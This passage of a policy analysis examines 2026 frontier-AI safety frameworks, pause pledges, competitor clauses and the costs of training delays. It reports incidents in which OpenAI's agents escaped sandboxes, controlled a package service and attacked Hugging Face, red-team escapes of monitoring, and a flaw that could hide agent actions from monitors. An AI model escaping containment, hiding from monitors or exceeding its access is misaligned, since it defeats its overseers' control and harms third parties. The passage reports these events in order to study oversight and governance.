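Improvisation had advantages. The agents' behaviour did not fit OpenAI's existing categories of safety and security incidents, and managers went further than any published threshold required. They could also adapt each pause to the problem, for example by moving safety research to the secure environments first. But the same discretion allowed the ExploitGym run to continue on 27 June and the tests to restart on 7 July, two days after responders discovered that agents controlled the package service. A simple rule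 that any unauthorised internet access stops the run would have applied as early as May. It would have caused false alarms and lost work, though probably less lost work than the two-week pause in training that followed.

### How well the repairs held

In August, OpenAI described several layers of protection meant to stop one compromised workload from reaching the internet by itself. A month later, a research model got online through a configuration error, so the repairs had not closed off internet access, the kind of access that had mattered most in July.

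They may still have reduced the damage. In July, agents operated outside their test environments for days before anyone at OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the access in September was brief and limited, and that the company contained it. The wider pause also shows that managers had become more willing to stop. But much of this improvement is in detection and response, and two incidents of different kinds are too few to measure it.

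OpenAI tested the next set of repairs before restarting, which it had not done thoroughly enough in early July. Teams of its own agents tried to escape, and they got out of sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated where they should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

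That assurance is modest, because the July agents were prepared to work for days on routes that were far from trivial. On 22 October, METR and Redwood announced that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

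One of the flaws OpenAI's agents discovered, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, shows why such repairs are never quite finished. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A company that installed every official update would still have been running the faulty code in September.

Since October, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access. This is a better safeguard than another filter because it removes a whole class of configuration errors. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet access either, and got out through a service that did. OpenAI has since removed that service from its research sandboxes. How well the ban works will depend on what else a sandboxed agent can reach.

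## What the frameworks allow when a rival is less careful

OpenAI stopped training its strongest models twice in 2026, and its rivals had no obligation to stop too. A developer that pauses alone, or spends months on safeguards nobody else uses, may fall behind a less careful company. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all address this problem with competitor clauses, which make a safeguard depend on what other developers do.

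### What a careless rival changes

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune reported criticism of a line in which the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is narrower than that line suggests. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only in the same area, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. It must also meet these conditions:

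- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back up that claim.

If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the last condition with very weak ones. Most of the protection therefore comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

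Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when none of these conditions applies. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. A careless rival could therefore make an ordinary approval easier without OpenAI announcing any adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so outsiders might still learn that a rival's safeguards had influenced the decision.

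Google DeepMind routinely makes this kind of comparison in its assessments. When it decides whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough for release, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected. If they are, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than its framework recommends, provided the security at least matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, has to do better than the less careful rival. Google DeepMind's framework also does not require a public announcement, though the company aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

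Google DeepMind says some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If thieves can steal an equally capable model from a poorly secured company, better security at Google protects Google's property but does little for the public. This reasoning is sound for theft and many kinds of misuse, but less convincing for a model that escapes its own developer's control. Google DeepMind is more careful in that case. Its listed factors for judging safeguards against research and misalignment risks include the model's own tendencies and past incidents, but not the models that rivals have released.

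Unlike OpenAI, which starts with a requirement and specifies when it may weaken it, Anthropic starts with no general duty to delay and specifies when one arises. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy applied these duties to "highly capable" models, defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case for safety, it must at least match their overall protection, delaying if necessary. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a safeguard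 a competitor has introduced if it is much better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. This effort need not include a delay.

These promises leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or simply secretive. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and, for each one, an independent 70 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence of good safety measures. Its chance of obtaining it for all four is

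0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

so even in a fairly careful industry the duty would usually not apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The duty for a developer in the lead is hardly easier to trigger. With OpenAI working towards an automated AI researcher, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close.

Supporters of these clauses accept that they are weak. A firmer promise to stop whenever Anthropic lacked evidence about its rivals could force it into a very costly pause that helped nobody. The clauses could become more useful if developers showed one another convincing evidence of their safety measures, because each would then have a reason to match the rest. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

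### The pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise much more. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it described its original September 2023 policy as a public promise. Anthropic would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that held the risks to an acceptable level.

Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 protection before that protection was ready, Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If these were not enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also compare any model in pre-training with the one that needed protection. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until it had put the required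 security in place and established that the security was sufficient.

Anthropic had to pause training only if it had not protected the weights against theft, even if its safeguards against misuse were unfinished. It also expected that, with interim measures in place, it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete its weights.

The pledge also had an exception, set out in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because it would add little to that risk. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. METR, which introduced this type of policy, had suggested a similar exception in 2023.

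In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge with one set of plans for itself and a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry. It tries to promote the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares the old requirements with both parts of version 3.0.

| | Required of Anthropic in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommended for every frontier developer |
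|---|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Help for expert teams to make new weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, with details to follow | ASL-3-strength protections for more uses; advice to policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
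| Sabotage by AI systems | For a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable | An account of the risk and the monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Dramatically faster AI research | Security against states at a minimum; a written case on misalignment also expected | Security research, logging, alignment tests and reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, the developer's own staff and the models themselves |

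The safeguards against known weapons remained firm commitments. Security against attacks by states, which had been a condition for going ahead with the most capable models, became a recommendation, as did making the case that a model would not sabotage its developer.

The level of security Anthropic recommends also depends on who joins a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members would need to guard against the most capable likely thieves outside the regime, but not against one another. The standard would therefore become easier to meet as more companies and countries joined. It is hardest to meet for a developer acting alone, as Anthropic was under the old policy.

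### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

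The argument depends on how much a pause would help and how much ground it would lose. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 4 percent if a careful developer leads the field and 10 percent if a careless one does, and that the careless one has a 30 percent chance of leading. The overall risk is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 percent

Suppose a pause cut the careful developer's risk to 1 percent but raised to q the probability that the careless developer would lead. The overall risk would then be 1 + 9q percent, and the pause would make the world safer as long as q stayed below about 53 percent. With these invented numbers, a short pause that barely changed who was ahead would be clearly worthwhile, but one that lasted for years might well not be. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason not to promise a pause of unlimited length in all circumstances, but a weaker reason not to promise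 any pause at all.

One concern was that the old policy could have required a very long pause. Supporters of the rewrite say that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years. The leaders saw no realistic way to secure the company against state-backed thieves by then without halting development, possibly for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

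They also doubt that one developer pausing alone would serve as a warning to others. There may be a long period when a developer can't show that a model is safe but also can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. If the developer stopped during that period, outsiders might dismiss it as alarmist, and some rivals would see an opportunity to raise money and hire its staff. A leading company may also be more persuasive when it proposes that everyone slow down than one that has already fallen behind.

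Supporters also argue that the fixed rules had begun to distort Anthropic's safety work. The requirement to guard model weights led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it hard to copy something as large as a model unnoticed. These measures were probably useful, but they may have drawn effort away from ordinary security improvements that protect against many more threats. The goals for the next level were also so distant that staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline came late.

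Supporters also say that Anthropic had a strong incentive in practice to avoid finding that a model had crossed a threshold, as GovAI had identified, though they do not think this led to unreasonable judgements. They prefer ambitious but achievable goals, like those in the Roadmap. The filters against biological weapons show that such a goal can produce results. But the threat of a pause was still in force at the time, so the filters do not show that the goal would work as well without it.

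### What the pledge was worth

Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the developer. If everyone expects a developer to drop its promise once a rival gets close, the promise gives neither rivals nor governments a reason to change their plans. The people who judge whether a pause would be futile may also own shares in the company it would hurt.

Both versions of Anthropic's policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose changes, which the board could approve after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the pledge never bound the board against its will. Defenders say the pledge was still hard to change, because work on the new version began in February 2025 and took a year. That work may have delayed the change, but Anthropic still removed the pledge before it required the company to stop work.

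The exception in Anthropic's old policy would have been harder to use. It applied only if a rival created a serious risk by passing a threshold, or coming close to one, without equivalent safeguards, and it required Anthropic to admit publicly how dangerous AI systems had become. By the company's own account, the situation it feared had not arisen as of February 2026. Rewriting the policy allowed Anthropic to drop the pledge without making that admission.

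Supporters of the rewrite considered waiting until the exit applied but decided against it. Waiting would have left staff with two incompatible sets of goals, and a last-minute change might have taught other companies that they could abandon safety promises whenever those became inconvenient. Supporters also expected hardly anyone to react to the admission. These are reasonable points about timing, but Anthropic could still have stated publicly in February how it would recognise a situation that called for a pause. Supporters accept that it might sometimes be right to pause alone, but they do not believe they can describe those circumstances in advance reliably enough to commit to them.

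The dispute is also about trust. Critics say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured them that the policy was binding, and that people made career decisions because of it. Defenders respond that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that they have seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Some defenders accept that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment.

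The layout of version 2.2 helps explain why people understood the pledge so differently. Anthropic put the pledge in the first sentence and the exit in a footnote on page 13, attached to a paragraph about policy changes. People who read only the summary had good reason to think the pledge was firm. They would have had to read the rest carefully to learn that it could lapse and that the board could change the policy even without using the exit.

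Another objection is that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for slowing down as fixed, although a leading developer can influence public opinion. On this view, a company that drops a safety promise because of competition should say loudly that competition is forcing it to take risks. Anthropic did argue in version 3.0 that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety arguments, and Amodei publicly called for a slower pace seven months later.

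Supporters of the rewrite doubted that any leading company would stop for long because of a voluntary policy. Events in 2026 broadly fit this view. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work though no pledge required it, but only for days or weeks, and mostly in response to incidents. This suggests that a company can manage a short pause on its own, which weakens the claim that stopping alone is always futile, but no company has yet tried a long one.

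### When everyone adds only a little

Every clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards rests at least partly on the marginal-risk argument that its own models add little to a danger others have already created. Each developer can be right about this even when together they add a great deal to the danger.

Suppose that existing public models create a 2 percent yearly risk of a catastrophic attack. Three developers are about to release stronger models, and an attacker who could freely use any one of them would raise the risk by 8 percentage points. The models' safeguards are weak, so the attacker has an independent 80 percent chance of getting past each developer's. Once n developers have released their models, the risk in percent is

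2 + 8 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The risk is about 9.7 percent with two models available and about 9.9 percent with all three. Each developer can therefore correctly say that, given the other two releases, its own adds less than 0.3 percentage points, even though the three together increase the risk almost fivefold.

The same example shows why Anthropic does not want to act alone. If one developer improved its safeguards so much that the attacker's chance of getting past them fell from 80 percent to 10 percent, the overall risk would drop by only about 0.2 percentage points, because the attacker would use another model. If all three did so, the risk would fall much further, to about 4.2 percent. A developer acting alone would therefore bear the full burden of better safeguards for a small benefit.

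OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully increase" overall risk would not solve this problem, since each developer in the example could claim to meet it. The requirement to confirm what a rival has already done is more useful. The first developer to release a model would raise the risk from 2 to 8.4 percent and could not cite a rival's release to justify doing so. Anthropic's old exit clause was looser because it also applied when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. Two developers with such a clause could each have cited the other's plans before either had released anything.

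The argument is also much weaker for accidents. An attacker needs only one suitable model, but every developer's agents can cause harm. If each of three developers has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is almost 3 percent, and any one of them can remove about a third of it alone. Better safeguards at OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, however careless OpenAI's competitors were. A careless rival is therefore a poor reason to weaken monitoring or containment, unless the time these safeguards take would let that rival take the lead.

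The clauses can also reinforce one another. For example, a new company might build a model that greatly accelerates AI research and do little to protect its weights. OpenAI could confirm this, judge that lowering its own security would hardly change the overall risk, and reduce it to slightly above the newcomer's level. Google DeepMind could then decide that its security is adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models. Anthropic would no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, so its duty to match their protection would not apply. None of the three would have broken its framework, but each would have made it easier for the next company to justify doing less.

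The clauses permit these steps but do not require them, and Anthropic has set conditions on using the marginal-risk argument. If it finds that the industry as a whole is creating high risk and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant risks from its own models even when its marginal contribution is small. In the example, this would mean reporting the 9.9 percent as well as the 0.3 points. The comparison is limited by what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and much of the information it would need about their unreleased models and internal safeguards is secret.

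## What a delay costs the developer that takes it

The case against one developer pausing on its own depends on how far it falls behind while it waits. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Figures on the pace of AI progress and on the company's finances allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic loses by waiting.

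### A training run moved to January

Anthropic delayed only pre-training. Smaller-scale work continued, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that this work would recover some, but not most, of the lost time, according to the Russian magazine Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The company also kept selling its existing models. Its hold on some new releases, described earlier, is a separate measure.

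Amodei wanted the extra time to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that he stressed that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), and it decides for itself what counts as satisfactory.

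The delay also takes some of Anthropic's researchers away from their usual work. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six weeks of work by 100 people is about 12 person-years. If they stay in their new jobs after January, they will be away from their previous work for longer than the delay itself.

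Some of this work is in Anthropic's commercial interest. Mathur describes highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed, and a project to replace outside suppliers' software with Anthropic's own. These measures make it harder to steal the model weights and the research methods behind them. A rival that stole either could catch up without doing the research, so although the delay reduces Anthropic's lead, the part spent on security also protects it.

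The decision may also be older than the announcement. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported in October that Anthropic had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property. The company disclosed the delay in its IPO prospectus. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, treats the two delays as the same one. This is plausible because the stage of training, purpose and rough length all match, but it is an inference.

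### Fourteen days before a model helps to build the next

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt.

The wait is meant as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and it applies when a new model could start to speed up work on its successor. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests why the company might hesitate to go further. He thinks its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

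The exemption leaves a grey area. For example, Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments to make its models better aligned, but better environments may also make them more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself draws the line between the two kinds of work, and that Amodei's essay does not commit anyone to checking what the new model does during the 14 days.

### What six weeks are worth

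The Epoch Capabilities Index gives one way to put a size on these delays. The best score on it has been rising by about 14 points a year. If progress stopped completely for d days, the loss would be

points lost = 14 × d / 365

Time horizons give another. If they double every four months, or about 122 days, the same stop would leave a developer's horizon shorter by a factor of

2^(d / 122)

For comparison, models that took first place on the index have held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table applies these figures to Anthropic's two measures and to OpenAI's 11-day pause in September.

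| | Anthropic's six-week delay | Anthropic's 14-day wait | OpenAI's 11-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on Epoch's index | 1.6 | at most 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Factor lost in time horizon | 1.27 | at most 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Share of a median spell in first place | 86 percent | at most 29 percent | 22 percent |

A six-week delay would put a developer behind by a factor of 1.27 in horizon, so when a rival's model reaches 16 hours, the delayed developer's would be at about 12.6. It would also put the developer 1.6 points behind on the index. That is roughly the difference between one good model and the next, and slightly more than the 1.1 points that separated Claude Opus 5 from Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own version of the index.

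These estimates assume that Anthropic progresses at the same steady pace as the frontier as a whole, and that a six-week delay in pre-training makes the finished model six weeks late. If smaller-scale work recovers up to half of the lost time, the loss is between 0.8 and 1.6 points. The loss is larger if progress is faster than the long-run trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's newer results, the factor rises to 1.30. The seven-week median is only a rough comparison, because a model can lose first place to a newer model from the same company.

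For the 14-day wait, half a point is an upper bound, because capability research does not stop. Staff carry on with the previous model and can prepare experiments for the day the wait ends. They lose only the extra speed that the new model would have given them. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, the time lost is

14 × (1 − 1/r) days

METR's estimate for Anthropic implied that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even if a single new model provided all of that speed-up, the wait would set the developer back 5.8 days, or about 0.2 points. If the new model made research 20 percent faster than its predecessor, the setback would be 2.3 days, or less than 0.1 points. But the wait applies to every frontier model, so four in a year would set the developer back by up to 56 days.

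### Racing to the precipice

A loss of one or two points would hardly matter to a developer with no close rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why it can matter a great deal in a race. In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

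μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team gains little by taking more risks. The last variable, enmity (e), measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Consider the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε × s × e / μ on average. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

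s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, e = 1 | 50 percent | 63 percent | 63 percent |
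| Five teams, e = 1 | 70 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| Three teams, e = 0.5 | 0 percent | 44 percent | 40 percent |

More teams and more enmity between them make this race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to set them for the average case.

When everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, the leader uses exactly its lead for precautions. A developer two months ahead could then do six weeks of extra safety work and still finish first, while a developer one month ahead would lose the race by doing the same.

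Several of these assumptions fit the developers of 2026 well. Only a few developers are at the frontier, safeguards take time, and public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead, which puts the developers near the right-hand column. Amodei's reasons for not stopping include a form of enmity, since he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The assumption of a single finish line fits much less well. First place on the index changes hands every couple of months, and customers buy from several companies at once, so a developer that falls behind loses some sales and can catch up with its next release. In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a routine test. The model's teams also cannot make agreements or benefit from a reputation for care. The authors acknowledge that the model is simple and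 suggest refinements, such as letting the level of enmity vary between teams.

Amodei argues that a reputation for care is valuable. When recruits come to Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If he is right, a developer that visibly delays makes up for part of what it loses by gaining recruits and influence. He adds that this works best for the company in the lead, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to stay ahead encourages its rivals to race as well. Since Amodei accepts that Anthropic could still set an example from second place, Mowshowitz thinks the benefits of being first don't justify racing for it.

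*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. This suggests that a delay may harm a developer later, when it has fallen behind and is more tempted to skip the next precaution, though a game cannot show what a company with lawyers and shareholders would do.

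*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is worthwhile. Supporters of racing treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate the prize and leave out much of the danger, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. On this view, the competitive position lost in the six-week delay was worth less than it seems, because keeping it would have carried risks of its own.

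### Revenue and the stock market

Anthropic made its decision at a commercially awkward time. It had listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, ABC News reports. The listing valued the company at up to $2 trillion on the first day, although Scripps News put its value at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before. Mowshowitz calls this growth slow by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company struggled against OpenAI and others over the summer. At 45 percent a quarter, revenue grows by about 19 percent in six weeks. If the delay set all of this growth back by six weeks, a quarter like the third would bring in about $2.6 billion less, a drop of 16 percent.

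That figure is probably far too high, at least for now. The delay affects a model that Anthropic had not begun to train, so any loss of sales will come months later, and growth also depends on existing models, prices and computing power. Anthropic could also afford the delay, because it had about $131 billion on hand. But it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power and needs to keep growing. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV. Amodei wrote that holding back models, for sale and for internal use, had already led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News.

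The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement is weak evidence of what the six-week delay cost the company. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher, at $106.45, but Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors had also known about the delay for a month if the October disclosure referred to the same one.

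On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI, too, said that its pause in September had hurt its competitive position, Business Standard reports. The pause was much shorter than Anthropic's delay, but it stopped most work on OpenAI's strongest models, so the table's assumption that progress halts is more accurate for OpenAI. In September, Altman had written that slowing down would be "well worth this cost", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

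Permanent safeguards can reduce the work a developer gets done by more than a pause would. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers. On a fixed budget, OpenAI can therefore do only 83 percent (1/1.2) as much work with those models, which over a year is equivalent to losing almost nine weeks of work.

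### Is six weeks substantial, and are 14 days trivial?

ABC News reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and 12 to 23 percent of the lead over Chinese models. The index gives a similar impression. Amodei's description is fair if the delay is measured by what a company can lose to its rivals.

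Anthropic gave up more when it held back Mythos, however. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had lasted from February to June and had probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. The blog also says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training begins. It still argues that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

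Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, has a different objection. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he considers how much time the 14-day wait would buy for everyone else. He assumes that Anthropic will build six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its models, and that no progress happens during the waits. The world would then gain

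6 × 14 = 84 days

which is less than three months. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic, and they are. If each wait costs Anthropic only the 5.8 days estimated above, six of them would gain about five weeks. He compares Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

Amodei and Häggström are discussing different measures, and each can be right about his own. Six weeks is a significant loss for a company whose rivals are a few months behind, while losing 14 days barely hurts it and gives society very little extra time. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step and wants the law to require a longer one of every developer. Häggström thinks a company on course for disaster should delay it whatever its rivals do. They disagree more deeply about whether Anthropic is on that course. Amodei believes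 AI can be built safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Someone who shares that belief can reasonably weigh six weeks against a commercial lead, but if Häggström is right about the danger, the lead should hardly count.

The 14 days could still be useful for testing. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for the same length of time, ten business days, before its release. The wait is therefore long enough for about one outside assessment before a new model starts work on its successor. It leaves almost no time to fix the model if the assessment goes badly, so it would protect people better if it lasted until the tests gave a satisfactory result.

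## Proposals for a pace that binds every developer

If every developer stopped for the same six weeks, each would stay about as far ahead or behind as before, and the next advance would just come later. The idea of a common pace dates back at least to May 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested an agreed limit on how much AI could improve in a year, with an international authority to inspect developers. The company wanted people around the world to decide on the bounds democratically, but admitted that it did not yet know how.

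In the autumn of 2026, Amodei and OpenAI returned to the idea in more detail, but neither has named the capability level at which developers would have to stop.

### Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Pacing, as he defines it, means that developers keep training models but improve them slowly enough to make them safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

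Amodei had two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

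He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not have studied those problems. Today's models show such behaviour. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave developers even a year or two more and they spent it on alignment.

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because an agreement on pace is worth little if nobody can check it. They could see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims, Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic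 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei had already asked for compulsory testing in June, when he wanted Congress to go beyond President Trump's executive order on AI, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. His November essay goes further and outlines a law for frontier companies only. The technology site Diario TI sets out its five principles:

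- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
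- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency, such as the US government body CAISSI, would set the thresholds.

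Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to keep full recursive self-improvement from getting out of control, while letting people keep using AI as a research tool.

As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the time lost depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If the model would make research 20 percent faster, a wait of 60 to 90 days sets research back 10 to 15 days. If it would make research ten times as fast, the setback is 54 to 81 days. The rule therefore slows developers most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when people are most likely to lose track of it. If each generation builds the next and each has to wait, the rule also limits developers to six generations a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however fast the models work, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day wait.

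"Much more capable" would need a precise definition. Otherwise a developer could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never have to wait. An agency could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a wait. The embedded evaluators would also have to check that work done under the safety exemption really was safety work.

Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to a cap on computing power. Computing power is easier to measure, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing after two years. A capability threshold avoids this problem, but applying one involves the same difficulties in measuring capability that developers already have with their own frameworks.

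### OpenAI's limit relative to people

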